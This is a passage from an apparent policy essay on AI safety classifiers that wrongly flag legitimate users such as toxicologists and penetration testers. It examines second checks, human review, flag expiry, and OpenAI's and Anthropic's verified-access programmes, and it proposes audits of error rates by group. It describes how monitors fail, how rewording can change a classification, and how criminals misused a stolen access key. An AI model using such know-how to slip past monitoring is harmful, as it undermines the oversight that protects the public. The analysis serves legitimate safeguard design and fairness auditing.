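Wrong flags can also harm people who never use the model. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners using Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws. If a wrong flag stops a researcher from finding such a flaw, everyone who runs the software stays exposed. C should include that exposure, which could be a much larger harm than the researcher's lost time.

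### Narrower classifiers and second checks

Narrowing a classifier takes expert advice, new training data and fresh tests against attackers. Anthropic needed about two months to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier. The main risk is that attackers will imitate whatever the provider newly allows.

This remedy mostly helps people whom the provider never meant to restrict. If 9,000 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged specialists in the invented example had asked about restricted topics, a classifier that followed the provider's rules perfectly would still flag all 9,000, and precision would be only 9%. To help them, the provider would have to change its rules or find out who they are.

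A second check, like the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, examines flagged requests more thoroughly while the user waits. This takes computing power and time, but it lets a provider keep a sensitive first filter without refusing every request it flags.

A second check helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it confirms the flags on 95% of the flagged attackers and clears 95% of the flagged ordinary users. If it also clears 80% of the flagged specialists, 855 attackers, 2,000 specialists and 497 ordinary users remain flagged. Precision rises from 4.3% to about 26%, and for flagging to be worthwhile, a correct flag now has to prevent only three times as much harm as a wrong flag causes. But if the second check also reacts to the topic and clears only 20% of the specialists, precision reaches just 9%.

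OpenAI advises people whose requests fail the check to narrow them. For biology, that means focusing on safety, prevention or analysis and leaving out procedural details that the purpose doesn't require. A student can often do this, but a toxicologist who needs to know a dose can't leave it out. Rewording is also harder in a second language. OpenAI warns that different wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. That is generally fair, but a classifier that misclassified the original request may well classify the reworded one correctly.

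Users can contest a block, but not quickly. A thumbs-down on a response doesn't immediately lift an account-level check. Someone whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked can write to OpenAI support with the exact message, the time, the model, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task. Doing this for every block could easily take longer than asking the original questions.

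### Human review and flags that expire

A provider could have a person read the flagged conversations before it bans anyone. Spending ten minutes on each of the 20,849 flagged accounts in the invented example would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people, which a large provider can afford.

Review also intrudes on privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of almost 20,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Some of those conversations would contain medical cases or the names of a journalist's sources. A provider can limit this intrusion by first showing reviewers only the flagged exchanges, and showing more of the account only if those leave doubt.

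A tired reviewer who sees 22 innocent accounts in every 23 may get used to clearing them and start clearing everything, or may assume that the monitor detected something the reviewer missed. A provider could measure how often this happens by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. While a review is pending, the provider can move the flagged user to a weaker model, so that an attacker doesn't keep full access if the review is slow.

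A flag that expires protects people from old mistakes. OpenAI's account-level checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them, so the benefit depends on how often someone is flagged. The specialist in the earlier example receives two wrong flags a month and the ordinary user 0.2. Suppose that a single flag triggers extra checks, that each new flag restarts the clock, and that flags arrive independently. The share of time a user spends under extra checks is then

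1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the average number of wrong flags in the period for which a flag counts.

| How long a flag counts | Specialist's time under extra checks | Ordinary user's time under extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6% | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 37% | 5% |
| 30 days | 86% | 18% |

If flags never expired, nearly all specialists and 91% of ordinary users would be under extra checks after a year. Expiry therefore helps everyone, but a 30-day limit helps specialists only a little, because they will usually be flagged again before the earlier flag expires. A provider could also delete any flag that a reviewer has cleared, so that it can't count toward the next sanction.

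Patient attackers benefit from expiry too, because they can spread their requests over several months. OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need weeks or months of help, so a very short limit would undermine the checks where they matter most.

### OpenAI's verified access

All these remedies are meant to judge users more accurately from what they write. Verified access instead loosens the safeguards for people who prove who they are.

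OpenAI began its programme for security work in February 2026, calling it a framework based on identity and trust. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the programme by explaining that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or to attack it. Teams that needed still more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

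By spring 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows how they differ. One example prompt was a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, software for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 flagged the chat or offered a defensive alternative, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit. Another prompt was a request to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 declined even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the test. OpenAI offered that model only in a limited preview, to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

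OpenAI chose these examples itself, and they don't show how often approved users are still wrongly refused. They do show the main advantage of the approach, which is that the provider can use what it knows about two people to answer them differently even when they send the same words.

Knowing who someone is doesn't establish that they have permission for a particular test. A verified tester could still attack a former employer's systems. OpenAI says that expanding access further will require more confidence about which systems people target and whether the work is authorised.

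Approved users also have to protect their accounts. From June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, while organisations can confirm that their own login system resists phishing. In workspaces that an organisation manages, access covers only approved internal users and can't extend to customers.

OpenAI's programme for biology is harder to enter. OpenAI says that eligible researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply, so a toxicologist without an institution can't. Applicants have to ask their account representative for an application. A university with a large contract has a representative, but a small poison centre whose staff pay for individual subscriptions probably doesn't. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Accepted applicants get more detailed answers on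 dual-use subjects, although the models still block anything associated with weapons.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes much more detailed rules. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
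| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | Also proof of the team's experience or accreditation | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and of work that Red Team Access doesn't cover |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

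To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one recognised form of proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic says meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

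A self-employed penetration tester can apply as an individual only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. The tester could register a business and apply for Red Team Access, but a business with one tester can't show two certificates, so it would need one of the proofs meant for established firms. Even then, approval covers only the applicant's own systems and independent bug-hunting. Client work, which is how most penetration testers earn their living, needs separate approval.

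The programme is more open to independent researchers than this suggests. Open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can get Defense Access as individuals, with a photo ID and a paid subscription. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It speculated that Anthropic favoured people with public work linked to a particular organisation, such as conference talks or named vulnerabilities, but it based this on only a few early approvals under a previous version of the rules. The current rules for Red Team Access do ask for this kind of evidence.

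Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. The approval covers only the uses described in the application, for a single organisation, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke it. If a block looks like a mistake, the user can submit a form and staff will review that block. The developer with the customer export tool got less than this from OpenAI.

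The security requirements are meant to stop criminals from using an organisation's access. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen an organisation's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires applicants to replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, which a bank already has but a volunteer project may not.

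No evidence of good standing is perfect. A record of bug rewards shows skill, but an extortionist can have one too. One attacker in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

A biologist can't use the cyber programme, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic therefore set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so approval gives a biologist looser safeguards on a model Anthropic already sells to everyone, rather than access to a more capable one.

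Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic planned to include international partners. By the time of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply.

The programme is meant for professional research and development. That clearly includes someone designing an antivenom, but it may not include a toxicologist who spends the day advising hospitals about patients and publishes nothing.

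Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2 is available to "vetted organizations", but individuals can get the same model through Defense Access, so it's unclear from this wording whether an independent toxicologist could join the biology programme.

There appear to be no published figures on how many people have applied to any of these programmes or been turned down. The closest figure is for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier arrangement for giving selected defenders its strongest cyber model, which Tolomia reports was growing to roughly 200 organisations. Without the number of applicants, we can't tell what share were accepted.

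### Who can't get verified

Students often depend on someone else's status to get access. For example, Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, which doesn't loosen any safeguards, requires the applicant to be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. That person can then add the lab's researchers, but a doctoral student whose supervisor doesn't apply can't join. Security students have a better chance, since OpenAI lists security education among the uses it wants Trusted Access to support. But a beginner who has to describe their security work may not have done any yet.

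The programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a freelance journalist who analyses extremist leaflets has no programme to apply to. One who examines spyware on a source's phone might qualify for Defense Access as an individual researcher, but would have to give Anthropic proof of identity and, by default, let it keep the conversations.

People in unsupported countries can't apply because they can't have an account. Others can lose access suddenly, as happened in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a few days after their release. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because it had no immediate way to check who was foreign. Even a well-run verification programme can't protect an honest researcher from such a decision. Anthropic also reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, and testers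 at a European power grid may not want another government to know what they plan to test.

Verification also doesn't help people a monitor wrongly flags because of their English or dialect. A shop assistant who writes African American English has no professional licence to show, and shouldn't need one to ask an ordinary question.

Verifying some specialists may make those left out worse off. The invented example has 50 specialists for every attacker. If 60% of the specialists get verified and no attackers do, 20 unverified specialists remain for every attacker. An unverified toxicologist then looks 2.5 times as suspicious as before, without having done anything differently. The provider would also receive fewer complaints from established professionals and could tighten the monitor for everyone else.

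Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic limits its own discretion somewhat by relying on accreditations that other bodies issue. An established firm can get these through its normal work, but a new competitor may need the blocked tools to do the work that qualifies it for one.

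### What applicants give up

Individual applicants to the Cyber Verification Program need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Techzine writes that, depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of the ID, a photo or video, and "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. If facial data leaks, applicants can't change their faces the way they could change a password.

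Verification is a greater burden for independent researchers, who have no colleague to do it for them. In an organisation, one person can verify on behalf of a whole security team, and the others don't have to show their faces to anyone.

Anthropic also requires programme members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default retention period is 30 days. Some organisations are exempt, and those that join Anthropic's scheme to review their own flags will keep the data on systems they control. A hospital in the scheme can keep its cases from Anthropic, but a doctor who asks about their own overdose may prefer that a stranger reads the flag rather than a colleague.

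The list of members is sensitive too. A thief who stole it would learn whose accounts can produce exploits or answer questions about pathogens. A provider could hold less of this information if a professional body checked each applicant and issued a token that confirmed only that the holder was, say, a registered doctor. The provider would have to trust that body and would need a way to cancel the token of anyone who misused it.

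### An audit of wrong flags by group

Judging any of these remedies requires the error rate for each group. An audit could measure these rates by starting with people whose professions are already known, so it would not have to guess professions from questions.

Auditors would recruit toxicologists, penetration testers, journalists and child-protection workers, along with non-native speakers, dialect speakers and a comparison group such as accountants. Employers or professional registers would confirm what the professionals do. The auditors should invite people without asking whether they have ever been flagged, since volunteers with a grievance would make the error rate look too high. A few participants might have bad intentions, but they would hardly affect the result if attackers are as rare as in the examples here.

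Participants would supply real questions from their work, with personal details removed. The auditors would then write matched versions that each change one thing.

| Version | Example | What a difference in refusals would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How soon do symptoms appear after an adult swallows oleander? | (comparison for the others) |
| Simpler English | If man eats oleander, how long until he is sick? | The effect of wording |
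| Harmless topic | How soon do symptoms appear after an adult catches a cold? | The effect of topic |
| Stated profession | The original, after "I work at a poison centre" | Whether the monitor believes claims that it can't check |

Auditors should send each version from a new account, then resend some from accounts with a long history of similar questions. If only the accounts with a history get refusals, account-level checks are probably responsible.

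To estimate a rate p to within a margin E with 95% confidence, the number of independent cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases per group.

Twenty questions from the same toxicologist tend to resemble each other, so they don't count as 20 independent cases. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. With 20 questions each and r = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the audit would need about 8,760 questions from 438 toxicologists.

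Auditors have to count account flags separately, with each account as a single case. To measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point, they would have to follow 1,825 toxicologists, which may be more than they could recruit. With 200, the margin would be about three points, but 200 accounts in each group would probably still be enough to show a tenfold gap, such as 5% compared with 0.5%.

Auditors can see refusals directly, but they need the provider to reveal account flags. In Europe, participants could also use their right of access to look for flags on their accounts. Bans are too rare to measure this way. If none of 1,825 accounts were banned, the auditors could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.16%.

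A provider could improve all of these numbers by making its monitor more lenient with everyone. The audit should therefore include harmful requests written by hired testers, and report both the share of these that the monitor catches and the wrong flags. It should also cover groups that the provider wasn't trying to help, because Amsterdam's correction for nationality made its welfare model less fair to parents. Auditors should repeat the audit after each major change, with questions the provider hasn't seen.

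### Auditing without a register of users

To do any of this, a provider needs only the participants' account names, in one mixed list that doesn't show who belongs to which group. It doesn't need to record every user's profession or origin. The auditors keep the group labels, match them to the flags the provider sends, and publish only totals. The provider might still guess from someone's questions that they are a toxicologist, but it could already do that.

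The provider may not even need the list for languages. It can compare flag rates by the language of the conversation, which it can see without knowing where the user comes from. Dialects are harder, because software that labels people's dialects would create the kind of record that speakers might fear. Using matched requests written by consenting speakers avoids this.

Providers could also survey their users with a technique called randomised response. The survey asks whether the user is a health professional and tells them to toss a coin first. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell what an individual's yes means, but the provider can still work out the total:

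true share = 2 × (share who answered yes − 0.25)

If 27% of all users and 35% of flagged users answer yes, health professionals make up 4% of all users and 20% of flagged users, so they are flagged at five times the average rate. With 10,000 answers from each group, the margins of error for these shares are about 1.7 points for all users and 1.9 points for flagged users. That is precise enough to measure health professionals as a whole, but poison-centre staff are too small a share of users to measure through the random noise the coin tosses add. Attackers might also lie, which would distort the results most among flagged users.
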